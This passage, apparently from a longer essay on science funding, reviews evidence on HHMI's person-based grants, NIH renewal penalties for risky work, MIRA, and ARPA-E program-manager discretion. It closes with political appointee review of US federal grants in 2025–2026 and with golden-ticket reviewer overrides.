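Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) chose HHMI and NIH for *Incentives and Creativity* because the two funders' rules differed in the ways that matter according to the theory.

| | NIH project grant, as studied | HHMI, as studied | HHMI now |
|---|---|---|---|
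| Length of term | typically three years | five years | seven years |
| First review | as strict as any other | lenient | must be successful for renewal |
| Feedback | limited | from leading scientists | scientific reviews and regular meetings |
| Changing course | aims fixed in advance | free | free |
| After a failed review | money stops | two more years | two more years |
| Way in | application | nomination by a university | application |

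HHMI investigators thought the first review was mainly a check that they had started new and uncertain projects. The second depended much more on results, as it should under Manso's model. According to Nintil, more than 80% of reviews end in renewal, and the median investigator keeps the support for 16 years.

The contrast with today's NIH is smaller than it looks in the table. Nintil points out that fewer than a tenth of R01 grants run for three years or less, and that the shorter figure comes from pooling grants awarded between 1960 and 2002. Since 2025, NIH has also paid for more grants in full at the start instead of a year at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*. Upfront payment protects a scientist during a grant but doesn't reduce the competition for the next one.

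HHMI has become more generous. GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work* reports that each member of the latest group will receive about $11 million over seven years, including salary, and that nearly 1,000 scientists competed for the 26 places. Investigators can renew indefinitely if they pass their reviews. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, those who don't pass keep their full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two years. Investigators who have already passed two reviews can ask to skip the next one and take up to five years to leave.

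Candidates need at least seven years' experience in an independent faculty post, and according to UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions*, the competition takes place only every five years. HHMI has a separate scheme for newer faculty, with a five-year term that it renews at most once.

### How the comparison worked

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with a control group of 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Private foundations award these prizes to young biologists whom senior biologists consider exceptional, so the controls resembled HHMI investigators far more closely than ordinary NIH grantees would have.

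The HHMI investigators and the controls were still not very similar. Before appointment, the HHMI investigators had published 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% by citations. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for such differences in two ways.

The first was propensity weighting. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as sex, degree, career stage, previous NIH funding and the number of highly cited papers with the scientist as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. They then gave more weight to controls with a higher estimated chance. In the usual form of this method, a control with an estimated chance p gets the weight p/(1 − p), so someone with a 50% chance counts nine times as much as someone with a 10% chance.

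The second was difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If HHMI investigators' output of top papers rose by 80% after appointment and the controls' rose by 20% over the same years, the estimated effect would be 50% (1.8 divided by 1.2). This method removes the effect of a lasting difference in talent, but not of a difference in how fast the two groups were already improving.

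### More hits and more flops

In the economists' preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment led a scientist to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. An earlier version of the study had larger numbers. MIT News reported in 2009 that HHMI investigators produced three times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners. It also reported that the economists had used a second control group of 92 scientists with long NIH grants called MERIT awards.

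After adjusting for the papers' ages, investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues give this result a great deal of weight because scientists who take bigger risks produce more strong papers and more weak ones. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to get better, their weak papers should have become rarer as their strong ones became more common.

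The argument is good, but the numbers support it less firmly than they seem to. Suppose a scientist would have published 100 papers, including 10 flops and five hits. Under the estimated effects, she would publish 139, including 13.5 flops and 9.8 hits. The share of hits rises from 5% to 7%, but the share of flops hardly moves, from 10% to 9.7%, so the extra flops are about what the extra papers alone would produce. A higher share of hits with a steady share of flops still fits a bolder scientist better than one who simply improved at everything, but it also fits a more talented scientist with a bigger laboratory that publishes whatever it finishes.

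Keywords give more direct evidence of whether scientists pursued new ideas. Medical librarians label each biomedical paper with standard terms, which show how recent a scientist's topics are and how often they change. HHMI investigators worked on newer topics than the controls did, moved further from their own earlier topics after appointment, and drew citations from a wider range of journals.

In the unadjusted figures that Nintil reproduces, the overlap between old and new keywords was 18% lower for investigators than for controls, which is a sizeable change of topics. The newness of the topics differed by only about 0.027 years, or ten days, and this difference was not statistically significant under the simpler of the study's two methods. On this evidence, HHMI support led scientists to move into fields that were new to them, but it is much less clear that those fields were new to everyone.

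### Did HHMI just pick rising stars?

Scientists were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the results could reflect HHMI's skill at choosing them. Azoulay and colleagues interviewed senior HHMI staff about how they chose investigators and used the answers in their weighting. They also note that the prize winners had matched the investigators beforehand in the novelty of their topics and the breadth of their citations, and that similar judges, sometimes the same ones, sat on the prize committees. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that HHMI's panel was good at identifying people who were about to do pioneering work.

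Nintil thinks such a panel is quite likely. HHMI interviewed its finalists and had experts read their work, while the economists used career statistics that explained only 16% of the variation in who was appointed. The best of the 73 investigators eventually had 144 papers in the top 1%, compared with 38 for the best of the 393 controls. That gap is hard to reconcile with the two groups being equally able.

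Chance may also have made HHMI funding look more effective than it was. Some scientists owe their outstanding early records to luck rather than skill. Weighting favours the controls whose records most resemble those of HHMI appointees, including the lucky ones, whose output will later fall. If HHMI's panel could tell skill from luck, its appointees' output would keep rising while that of the weighted controls declined. The controls' output of top papers did decline after the appointment date, and Nintil notes that the article doesn't explain why.

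The size of the effect also depends on the method. The 96% figure comes from an estimator that Azoulay and colleagues describe as more vulnerable to trends already under way. Their simpler difference-in-differences estimate is 43%, which would still be a large effect for a change in grant rules, if the rules caused it.

Bold scientists might also have sought out HHMI, although in the 1990s they could not apply and had to be nominated by universities, which had very few places to fill. Nintil replies that a university that knows what HHMI looks for will nominate the same people who would have applied. By 2019 scientists could apply themselves, according to eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open* (2019), so a repeat of the study on recent appointees would have to deal with this self-selection directly.

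### Prestige, trainees and money

An HHMI appointment is a public honour that suddenly raises a scientist's status. *Status Spillovers*, by Reschke and two colleagues, uses these appointments to study how such a rise affects the attention that related papers receive. If other scientists cite investigators more because of the appointment, the number of highly cited papers will rise without any change in the science. But prestige should also raise citations to weaker papers, and HHMI investigators published more papers that almost nobody cited. Prestige alone therefore cannot explain the results, though it may have inflated the number of hits.

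Better trainees are a stronger alternative explanation for the HHMI investigators' results. The investigators trained about five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the controls did. Azoulay and colleagues think talented young scientists with a taste for exploration probably chose to join HHMI laboratories. If so, part of the gain came at the expense of the laboratories they would otherwise have joined, and that part would disappear if a funder offered the same terms to everyone.

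HHMI investigators also had more money. Nintil puts the award at about $1 million a year, and investigators could still hold NIH grants. Their NIH funding went from 1.35 times the controls' before appointment to 0.82 times by the end of their careers, which offset some of the difference in money. Stephan and Franzoni add that the study cannot separate the effects of the choice of people, the longer grants and the freedom from having to show early results.

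An evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award provides more evidence about the role of money. The award gives about ten scientists a year roughly $700,000 annually for five years, based on their record and a short outline of their plans. The evaluators compared 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with unsuccessful finalists, HHMI investigators, R01 holders with similar records, and a random selection of new R01 grants. They also had 94 experts rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

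The experts rated the Pioneers' papers about as highly as those of HHMI investigators and well above those of the matched R01 holders. The finalists' papers fell in between. The finalists are the most interesting group because the selectors had thought nearly as well of them as of the Pioneers. But they had slightly weaker records to begin with, so their lower ratings do not prove that the award caused the gap.

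Nintil's summary of the cost figures is less favourable to the Pioneers, who published more papers overall but fewer per dollar. The same money spent on randomly selected R01 grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most simulated selections, more total citations. The Pioneers' advantage was in their most-cited work. A funder should therefore probably choose ordinary grants if it wants the most citations for its money, though it has some reason to prefer the Pioneers if it wants a few exceptional papers.

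HHMI's results also cannot be expected to hold if a public agency gave similar terms to many more people. Azoulay himself has said it is unclear how well the model would scale. HHMI supports somewhat more than 250 investigators and takes fewer than 3% of applicants. Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* put HHMI's annual giving in 2018 at about $660 million, when the NIH budget was $37.3 billion. Tolerating early failure carries little risk when nearly everyone in the scheme is exceptionally able and hard-working. A wider scheme would include more people whose early failures were a sign of later ones, and its managers would find it hard to tell them from people who would go on to succeed.

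### What NIH panels penalise when grants come up for renewal

Manso's model also predicts that a scientist who takes risks during one NIH grant will find it harder to get the next. Azoulay and Greenblatt tested this on 103,164 grant periods held by 37,222 scientists between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed the grant after 45.2% of these periods.

They measured risk in four ways, using the papers that each grant produced. The first was the gap in citations between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers. The second was disruption, which the evaluators of Austria's 1000 Ideas also measured. The third, "pivoting", was the share of keyword pairs that the scientist had not used in the previous five years. The fourth, "standing out", was the share of keyword pairs that no other grantee of the same panel and institute had mentioned in that year's proposals. They adjusted for the scientist's age,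 sex, degree, citations and earlier funding, and for institution, year and panel.

| Measure of risk | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth compared with safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Spread of citations | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | 4.0 points lower |

The result for pivoting is the most relevant to person-based grants, which promise scientists the freedom to change direction. Some scientists had described a new direction in their original proposal, and the panel had approved it. At the next review, they were still penalized about as much as others who pivoted.

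Novelty on its own raised the chance of renewal about as much as risk lowered it. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured a grant's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had first appeared in any biomedical paper within the previous three years. The result suggests that panels like new topics but dislike uncertain ones, which complicates the usual complaint about them. A scientist who joins a fashionable field as it opens scores high on novelty while taking little risk. A new idea can also be easy to test. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, most doctors thought it absurd, but the first tests were fairly simple, and in one of them Marshall swallowed the bacterium himself.

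The penalties were generally larger for scientists on their first R01 and for those working in newer areas, and smaller for members of the US National Academy of Sciences. Azoulay and Greenblatt think panels are too cautious about newcomers and new fields, because panels should be least sure of their judgement there.

Another of their arguments for that view is weaker. Among grants that NIH renewed, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that NIH held risky grants to a higher standard. But the same pattern could appear under an equal standard if risky grants varied more in quality. If two groups have the same average and the same pass mark, those who pass from the more varied group will be better on average.

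Azoulay and Greenblatt present their results as associations. They could not see who had applied for renewal, so some grants may have gone unrenewed because the scientist didn't apply, although the overall figures suggest that most people do. They inferred how much risk a scientist took from how the papers turned out, and a panel that turns down a renewal after several weak papers may be reacting to the papers rather than the risk. Their sample also leaves out grants that produced no papers, which would include the worst failures. Azoulay (2023) earlier proposed that NIH repeat the analysis with its own records of applications, including rejected ones, and run randomized trials of changes to its review.

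### Longer and freer grants elsewhere

The evidence from Europe is less encouraging. European Research Council grants are long, generous and prestigious, and are awarded partly on researchers' records. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) compared how winners' and losers' publications changed after the decision, measuring risk by unusual combinations in the papers' references. According to the summary in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), early-career winners went on to do more risky work than unsuccessful applicants, but established winners did not.

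Even the early-career result may reflect a change in the rejected applicants more than in the winners, since young applicants whom the council rejected became more cautious afterwards. If so, the grants preserved winners' willingness to take risks rather than increasing it. Established scientists may have settled habits, or may already have had enough other money to do the work they liked. Either explanation would be a problem for HHMI's current scheme, whose applicants have all run a laboratory for at least seven years.

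NIH's largest experiment with person-based grants is the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which the National Institute of General Medical Sciences introduced in 2015 to give scientists more stability and flexibility. A MIRA grant lasts five years and covers all the work in a laboratory that the institute would support, and its holder gives up any other grants from the institute. According to *Mixed feelings about MIRA* in Genes to Genomes, applicants do not list specific aims, and reviewers focus more on the researcher's promise and past creativity and productivity than on preliminary data and experimental details.

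MIRA holders have found it much easier to keep their funding. The first grants came up for renewal in 2021, and FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biological societies, gives the rates:

| Group | MIRA renewed | R01 renewed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 45.3% |
| Established scientists | 94% | 48% |
| Those who had won the grant as newcomers | 72% | 33% |

In Manso's terms, MIRA penalizes failure less. Better science alone cannot explain so wide a gap, and some of it reflects who was in the scheme. For the first two years, established scientists could apply only if they already held two of the institute's R01 grants or one worth more than $400,000 a year (NIGMS 2022). R01 holders who had switched to a MIRA at renewal succeeded 53% of the time, close to the ordinary rate.

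MIRA holders also apply for fewer grants from other parts of NIH than similar R01 holders do, so the scheme probably saves them time. These figures don't show whether MIRA holders use their freedom. The institute could find out by applying Azoulay and Greenblatt's measure of pivoting to MIRA and R01 holders with similar records, ideally those who narrowly won or missed a MIRA.

The US National Cancer Institute has kept funding projects but given some newcomers more time, by adding two years to their five-year R01 grants. According to *From improvised to intentional*, an article on the careers of doctors who do research, the share who went on to win a second R01 rose by nearly 40%, to almost 35%. The extra years may have helped people stay in science, or the institute may have given them to people who would have stayed anyway. Like the MIRA renewals, a second R01 measures success by funding,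 which a scientist can win by being cautious.

### Judging the record instead of the idea

A person-based grant could have spared Capecchi from having to pursue his rejected project with money meant for other projects. But the funder would have had to choose him first, and a person-based scheme depends entirely on that choice. HHMI's judges in the 1990s looked for an important paper that a candidate had written without a former supervisor, and treated NIH funding as a sign that the candidate could run a laboratory. Candidates therefore usually had to win over project panels before they could get funding that didn't require those panels' approval.

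The effect on new ideas depends on who has them. Suppose again that 100 applicants compete for 20 grants, and 10 of the applicants have an idea that is both novel and sound. If the funder looks only at records, and records are unrelated to who has such ideas, its choice works like a lottery with respect to ideas. It can expect to support two of the ten, four times as many as a panel that gives each a 5% chance. If the ten are mostly newcomers with half the usual chance, the expected number falls to one.

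A lottery, though, would give those newcomers a fresh chance in every round, while reviewers who judge track records keep turning down the same people until their records improve. The gap between established and early-stage applicants can be wide. In 2016, 76% of established applicants for MIRA grants won, against 29% of early-stage ones, according to NIGMS. In 2018 the figures were about half and 37%. Some of the gap is to be expected, because established applicants were mostly continuing research that the institute already supported.

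Judging scientists by their records can also penalize novel work, as it did at the European Research Council. A scientist who has spent five years on a strange idea that has not yet worked has a thin record, and reviewers who never read the idea cannot tell whether it is sound.

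## Letting program managers choose

A program manager is a staff expert who reads the proposals, consults outside reviewers and then decides which ones to fund. The manager considers the idea itself, whereas some panels judge scientists by their records, and can fund it even if every reviewer dislikes it. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, is the best-known funder that works this way. Its energy counterpart, ARPA-E, also has outside reviewers score every full proposal, so its records show which proposals it would have funded by score alone.

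### How DARPA and ARPA-E work

DARPA hires scientists and engineers as program managers for short terms and lets them choose projects. The managers may ask for outside opinions but don't have to follow them. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) notes that people often justify the agency's budget by pointing to its early support for research that led to the internet and the Global Positioning System. Two famous successes are weak evidence of how well DARPA's managers choose projects in general.

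Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. Its managers, whose title is program director, serve for three years. Each designs a program around a technical target and invites proposals. One early program, BEEST, sought electric-vehicle batteries that would cost $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200.

Applicants first send a short concept paper. Outside experts comment on it, and the agency encourages some applicants to write a full proposal. Other reviewers then score the proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its scientific merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan, and the applicant can reply to their criticisms. The manager reads all of this and recommends a list to the agency's director, who nearly always accepts it. For BEEST, the manager picked nine of 74 proposals, from across the reviewers' ranking.

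The manager then supervises the projects and can change their milestones, budgets and timetables or end them early. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* lists this active management among the agency's defining features. It also describes a habit of blunt internal criticism. Managers pitch new programs to their colleagues, and several former managers thought the worst response to a pitch was for nobody to challenge it.

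### What ARPA-E's managers chose

Goldstein and Kearney collected the agency's records on two visits and interviewed nine current and former staff. They left out programs open to any energy technology, because several managers share those decisions. This left 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. Managers had chosen 31% of the proposals.

To estimate what panel review would have funded, Goldstein and Kearney ranked each program's proposals by mean score and drew a funding line after as many proposals as the manager had chosen. For BEEST, the nine proposals with the highest means would have won. They call a project "promoted" if the manager chose it from below the line. Of 165 projects completed by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. The share was 52% when they ranked proposals by lowest score and 47% when they ranked them by highest score. 28% of the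 projects fell below all three lines.

If managers had ignored the scores, about 69% of projects would have been promoted. By this measure, their choices were closer to a lottery than to a ranking. But a funding line based on three reviews is unreliable. Graves and colleagues' Australian analysis suggests that a slightly different panel would also have moved many proposals across the line, so other reviewers would probably have funded some of the promoted projects.

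Scores still mattered. Goldstein and Kearney used a linear regression to estimate how much a proposal's chance of funding rose with its scores, comparing each proposal only with others submitted to the same program. The table gives the change in that chance, in percentage points, for each extra point, with standard errors in brackets. Spread is the standard deviation of a proposal's scores.

| Scores included in the model | Change in chance of funding |
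|---|---|
| Mean | +19.4 (4.3) |
| Lowest | +7.8 (4.4) |
| Highest | +17.4 (2.9) |
| Spread | +6.0 (6.9) |
| Mean and spread | mean +25.1 (2.9), spread +13.7 (6.6) |
| Lowest and highest | lowest +2.6 (4.0), highest +16.1 (2.1) |
| Lowest, highest and median | lowest −3.3 (4.2), highest +5.6 (3.1), median +16.4 (3.3) |

If managers had funded the proposals with the highest mean scores, the first figure would have been about 47. Among proposals with the same mean, they tended to choose those that divided the reviewers. A proposal that scored 2, 3 and 4, a spread of 1, would have been about 14 percentage points more likely to be funded than one that scored 3, 3 and 3. Managers seem to have looked for proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, and a low score from another reviewer did not put them off.

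This preference was modest. A typical difference in the spread of scores changed a proposal's chance of selection by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 17 for a typical difference in the mean. When the model included the median, the effect of the highest score was significant only at the 10% level. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of the spread was no longer significant, but the effect of the highest score grew stronger.

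They also tested whether any of 15 words in the written reviews predicted funding after accounting for the mean score. Only "creative" clearly did. If one of three reviewers used it, the proposal's chance of funding rose by about 13 percentage points. But the word appeared in only 2% of reviews, and in 15 independent tests there is about a one-in-seven chance that at least one will pass the 1% significance threshold by luck. "Novel" appeared in 21% of reviews and made no difference.

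Reviewers who called a proposal innovative, risky or ambitious gave it higher scores on average, perhaps because ARPA-E had told everyone that it wanted high-risk proposals. Managers often overruled reviewers, but there is little sign that they were correcting a bias against new ideas.

The interviews suggest other reasons for the managers' choices. Managers wanted each program to include several technical approaches, so they compared similar proposals with each other rather than with the whole field. BEEST, for example, funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium. This preference for variety may help unfamiliar work more than a manager's taste for risk does, because a manager who already has three lithium projects has a reason to choose a proposal that uses something else. Outside reviewers typically saw only about six proposals, so they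 could not judge which ones would add variety. Some managers also gave less weight to reviewers they knew to be harsh or outside their specialty, and several ignored the scores and read the comments.

### Did the low-scoring projects do as well?

Goldstein and Kearney compared promoted projects with the others on publications, patent applications and "market engagement". Market engagement means private follow-on funding, a further government partnership, a new company, a stock-market listing, an acquisition or a commercial product. They adjusted for the program, the initial size of the award and the type of organization. The table shows how many percentage points more or less often promoted projects reached each outcome, for each of the three ways of setting the cutoff.

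| Outcome | Share of all projects | Low mean score | Low lowest score | Low highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 45% | −5.5 (7.6) | −2.3 (8.6) | +7.4 (7.3) |
| Patent application | 42% | +2.6 (11.6) | −14.0 (6.6) | −4.7 (8.1) |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 (8.5) | +0.8 (7.5) | +7.3 (9.1) |
| At least one of these | 75% | +4.2 (7.1) | −10.9 (6.2) | +4.7 (6.4) |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 (7.6) | −3.9 (5.3) | +5.2 (6.1) |

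Most of the differences are small compared with their standard errors. The exceptions are in the column for projects whose lowest score was low, which were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. Among 15 comparisons, one or two such results could easily be due to chance. Some of the hostile reviewers may also have noticed a real problem.

Goldstein and Kearney's data are too imprecise to firmly support their conclusion that promoted projects performed as well as the others. For projects with a low mean score, the 95% confidence interval for patent applications runs from about 20 points worse to 25 points better.

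The comparison also leaves out the most important proposals, the higher-scoring ones that managers turned down when they promoted lower-scoring ones. Nobody knows what those rejected proposals would have achieved. Suppose a manager gives six of ten grants to promoted proposals, and 75% of the funded projects produce something, whether promoted or not. The program would lose about one productive project through the manager's choices if 90% of the six displaced proposals would have produced something, and gain about one if only 60% would have. Goldstein and Kearney's results would look the same in both cases, and they acknowledge that they cannot compare funded projects with rejected ones.

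Similar results for high-scoring and low-scoring funded proposals don't show that the reviewers' scores were worthless. A sensible manager would fund a low-scoring proposal only if she had strong reasons of her own to believe in it, while weaker reasons would be enough for a high-scoring one. The two groups could then do equally well even if both her judgment and the scores were informative.

Managers also influenced the results after they had chosen the projects. The average project was meant to last 2.2 years and receive $2.1 million, but it lasted 2.7 years and received $2.4 million. A manager who has overruled the reviewers has a personal reason to want the project to succeed, and may give it more help. The results therefore reflect both the managers' choices and their later involvement, so a funder that let managers choose projects but not manage them might get worse results.

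The measures are short-term, since the oldest projects started only six years before the data end. Goldstein and Kearney expect the effects on the energy system to take decades. They cite earlier research, some of it by Goldstein, in which ARPA-E projects did well on patents and publications compared with projects funded by other parts of the Department of Energy. Those comparisons reflect everything the agency does differently, including the steering.

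Kearney discloses a possible conflict of interest, because he is an investor with The Engine Ventures, which has backed some of the companies that received ARPA-E money. The analysis began as consulting work for the National Academies' assessment of ARPA-E, and the assessment used it as evidence. The two should therefore not count as independent support for ARPA-E's methods.

ARPA-E could run a much better test. Whenever a manager wanted to replace a high-scoring proposal with a low-scoring one, the agency could toss a coin to decide which to fund, then track the funded projects. If 75% of projects in one group and 65% in the other produced something, the agency would need about 330 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, twice as many as the whole study had.

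### When NIH staff overruled the scores

NIH fellowship records allow part of the missing comparison because they include what later happened to rejected applicants. In *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, Ginther and Heggeness (2020) studied 14,276 people who applied for an F32 postdoctoral fellowship between 1996 and 2008. Panels scored the applications. Staff at each NIH institute then discussed them and made joint recommendations, and the institute's director or a delegate made the final decision.

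Only about one applicant in ten was in a funding round where staff followed the scores exactly. NIH used far less discretion elsewhere. Good Morning America cites a former head of NIH's review center, who estimated that institutes made exceptions for fewer than 5% of grants. Fellowships cost only about $60,000 each, so a mistake costs little.

Ginther and Heggeness drew their funding line as Goldstein and Kearney did. They call applicants "skipped" if staff passed over them despite a score above the line, and "reached" if staff funded them despite a score below it. They matched applicants by characteristics such as age, sex, race, degree, field and institute, and counted the NIH research grants each had won by 2015.

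Skipped applicants were 5.1 percentage points more likely than reached ones to win a research grant, and won 0.18 more grants on average, even though only the reached applicants had received the fellowship. The fellowship seems to have helped, since reached applicants were 7 to 8 points more likely to win a later grant than people with poor scores who had received nothing. Being skipped did some harm, because skipped applicants were 6.9 points more likely never to apply to NIH again than applicants whom staff had funded in score order.

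Ginther and Heggeness conclude that NIH would advance science most efficiently by funding applications in order of score until the money runs out. But they measure success by whether scientists win further NIH grants, which other NIH panels award. If panels share a prejudice against unfamiliar work, a young scientist whom one panel marks down will probably do badly with the next, and the prejudice will look like accurate prediction. The result is good evidence that panels can pick people whom later panels will like, but it doesn't show which group did newer work or whose findings were right.

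The staff may also have had other goals, because they were supposed to choose people whose research fitted their institute's priorities. They decided in meetings, whereas an ARPA-E manager chooses personally and then has to run the project. The study is therefore stronger evidence against giving a funding office loose discretion than against DARPA's version.

### How narrowly to define the problem

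A manager who defines the problem before anyone writes a proposal can exclude an idea more completely than a low score would. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of narrow definitions in a US Air Force scheme that gives research awards to small firms. The scheme's conventional competitions asked for specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need.

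Both kinds of competition used the same review process, in which three evaluators scored each proposal and the available money determined the cutoff. Howell and colleagues compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be nearly identical, so any later difference is probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–19 and had never won one of these awards.

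| | Open | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Typical first award | $50,000 for 3 months | $150,000 for 9 months |
| Later defense contract outside the scheme | +11.4 points | no positive effect |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 points | no positive effect |
| Later patent | +8.9 points | no positive effect |
| Further awards from the scheme | no effect | more likely |

An open award also made a firm 7 percentage points more likely to get a patent that drew on an unusually wide range of earlier technologies. The open competitions attracted younger firms, but that does not seem to explain the results, since open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Among the conventional competitions, winning increased patenting more when the topic was less specific.

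Evaluators' scores decided the winners in both kinds of competition, so the study doesn't show that managers choose better than panels. Freedom of topic may not be the only reason the open awards did better. Firms in the open competitions were supposed to work with a part of the Air Force that might buy their technology, and that introduction alone could lead to a contract. Contracts, investment and patents don't prove that a technology worked. Rathje, one of the authors, works for the Air Force.

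The findings still suggest that a manager should specify the goal and leave the method open. BEEST set targets for cost and stored energy but accepted any battery design. A scientist with a promising idea that was not a battery would have had to apply to one of the agency's open programs.

### What discretion depends on

Short terms are meant to keep managers from choosing cautiously to protect their careers. Goldstein and Kearney argue that someone who will leave in three years has no reason to build up a record of safe choices. Rotation also limits how long one manager's blind spots affect funding decisions. But managers leave long before anyone knows whether they chose well, so it is hard to hold them responsible for the results.

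Letting individuals choose can also help unusual ideas because experts disagree. Suppose that one expert in five would back a strange proposal. A panel of five that averages its scores would probably reject it every time. A single manager would fund it 20% of the time, and a scientist who could try four managers in turn would have a 59% chance of getting at least one yes. Bad ideas with a few enthusiasts would benefit equally, so this works only if managers are good at telling good ideas from bad ones. Scientists may also be unable to try several managers, since at ARPA-E the next manager may be working on an entirely different problem.

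Managers therefore need expertise, but experts are likely to know the applicants. ARPA-E's managers come from the same research community as its reviewers. If a manager has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another manager handles it. Goldstein and Kearney removed identifying details from their data to protect applicants, so nobody can use the data to check whether managers favored former colleagues.

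Written records make favoritism easier to detect. ARPA-E's managers are free to ignore the scores it collects, but there is a record whenever they do. Ginther and Heggeness propose an experiment to test whether records also improve decisions. NIH would randomly divide its review panels into three groups. In the first, staff could choose freely among the scored applications. In the second, they would have to follow written rules and document every exception. In the third, a lottery would choose among the applications with good scores.

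Some reformers want to give program officers more discretion without waiting for such a test. In its response to a White House request for ideas in November 2025, the think tank IFP recommended that agencies hire talented program officers and let them make funding decisions, as DARPA and ARPA-E do. It also conceded that there is more evidence about the problems of American science than about effective solutions, and called for units inside the agencies to run randomized experiments.

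Unrecorded discretion has a long history at NIH. According to a historian whom Ginther and Heggeness quote, institute directors had the final say in the late 1940s, and applicants learned little about why they had won or lost. Panels gained power over the following decades, partly because agencies faced political pressure to justify their choices. Defenders of peer review still value its resistance to corruption and political influence, which recent events in the United States have tested.

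### Political control of American grants

President Trump's executive order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register 2025), signed on August 7, gave political appointees a say over individual grants throughout the federal government. Before an agency awards a discretionary grant, a senior appointee or the appointee's designee must review it. These reviewers must use their "independent judgment" and may not routinely defer to anyone else's recommendations. Peer review can continue, but only as advice. Grants must advance the president's policy priorities where applicable, and agencies must try to write terms that let them end a grant when it no longer serves the agency's priorities.

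This resembles the DARPA model because one official can overrule the reviewers and stop a project, but an appointee needs no knowledge of the field. The order requires only one subject expert to review a scientific proposal. It sets no term limits and does not require appointees to record why they overruled a panel. It also directs agencies to include some recipients who might produce long-term breakthroughs. The power to cancel grants works against that aim, since scientists have less reason to start slow, uncertain work if a change of priorities could end it at any time.

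NIH has built some of this into its procedures. *Reviewing Grants for Priority Alignment* (December 2025) sets out how staff should check grants against the NIH director's statement of priorities. Under a separate funding strategy, NIH institutes weigh peer review alongside health priorities, the scientific workforce and the balance of existing projects. These are ordinary considerations for a funder, and their effect depends on who sets the priorities.

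In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would add appointee review and easier cancellation to the general regulations for federal grants. The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues that the rule would politicize the selection and cancellation of grants.

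Congress then temporarily blocked the rule in a law that also kept the government funded. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that the president signed it on September 2. The block lasts through December 11, 2026, and covers the proposed rule but not the August 2025 order.

Later in September, the White House considered going further at NIH. *White House Moves to Take Control of NIH Grants* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that a draft order would create an outside committee with power to veto grants that did not fit the president's agenda. Senators responsible for the budget objected, including the Republican chair of the appropriations committee, and the administration dropped the plan within days, according to *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (Roll Call,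 2026). *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026) reported that the plan could still return in another form.

The National Science Foundation has removed the provisions based only on the proposed rule from its draft guidance, but other agencies are still writing parts of the rule into their policies, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' organization that opposes the rule. In mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to extend the block, Federal News Network reported in *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026).

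No one seems to have published a measurement yet of how appointees' reviews have changed which research gets funded. To measure this, researchers would need the panels' scores for the proposals that appointees turned down. NIH restricts access to its application records, but researchers can request access, according to Ginther and Heggeness.

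## Letting one reviewer overrule the panel, and other ways to combine scores

A golden ticket lets one reviewer overrule the rest of the panel once to fund a single proposal, whereas a program manager can overrule reviewers repeatedly. A Danish foundation has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation wants to try them. No one seems to have published how the projects chosen this way turned out, so most of the evidence comes from studies of how reviewers' scores relate to later citations.

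### Two readings of a lone high score

Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 9, where 9 is best. Proposal A gets five 5s, and Proposal B gets one 9 and four 4s. Both average 5, so a panel that funds only proposals averaging at least 6 rejects both.

Supporters of golden tickets think B deserves another look, because the reviewer who gave it a 9 may know something the others don't. Suppose one of the five is a specialist whose scores are typically off by 1 point, and the others' by 2. The best estimate of a proposal's merit then gives the specialist's score four times as much weight as anyone else's. If the specialist gave B the 9, the estimate is 6.5, and the funder has rejected a proposal it should have funded because it used the plain average.

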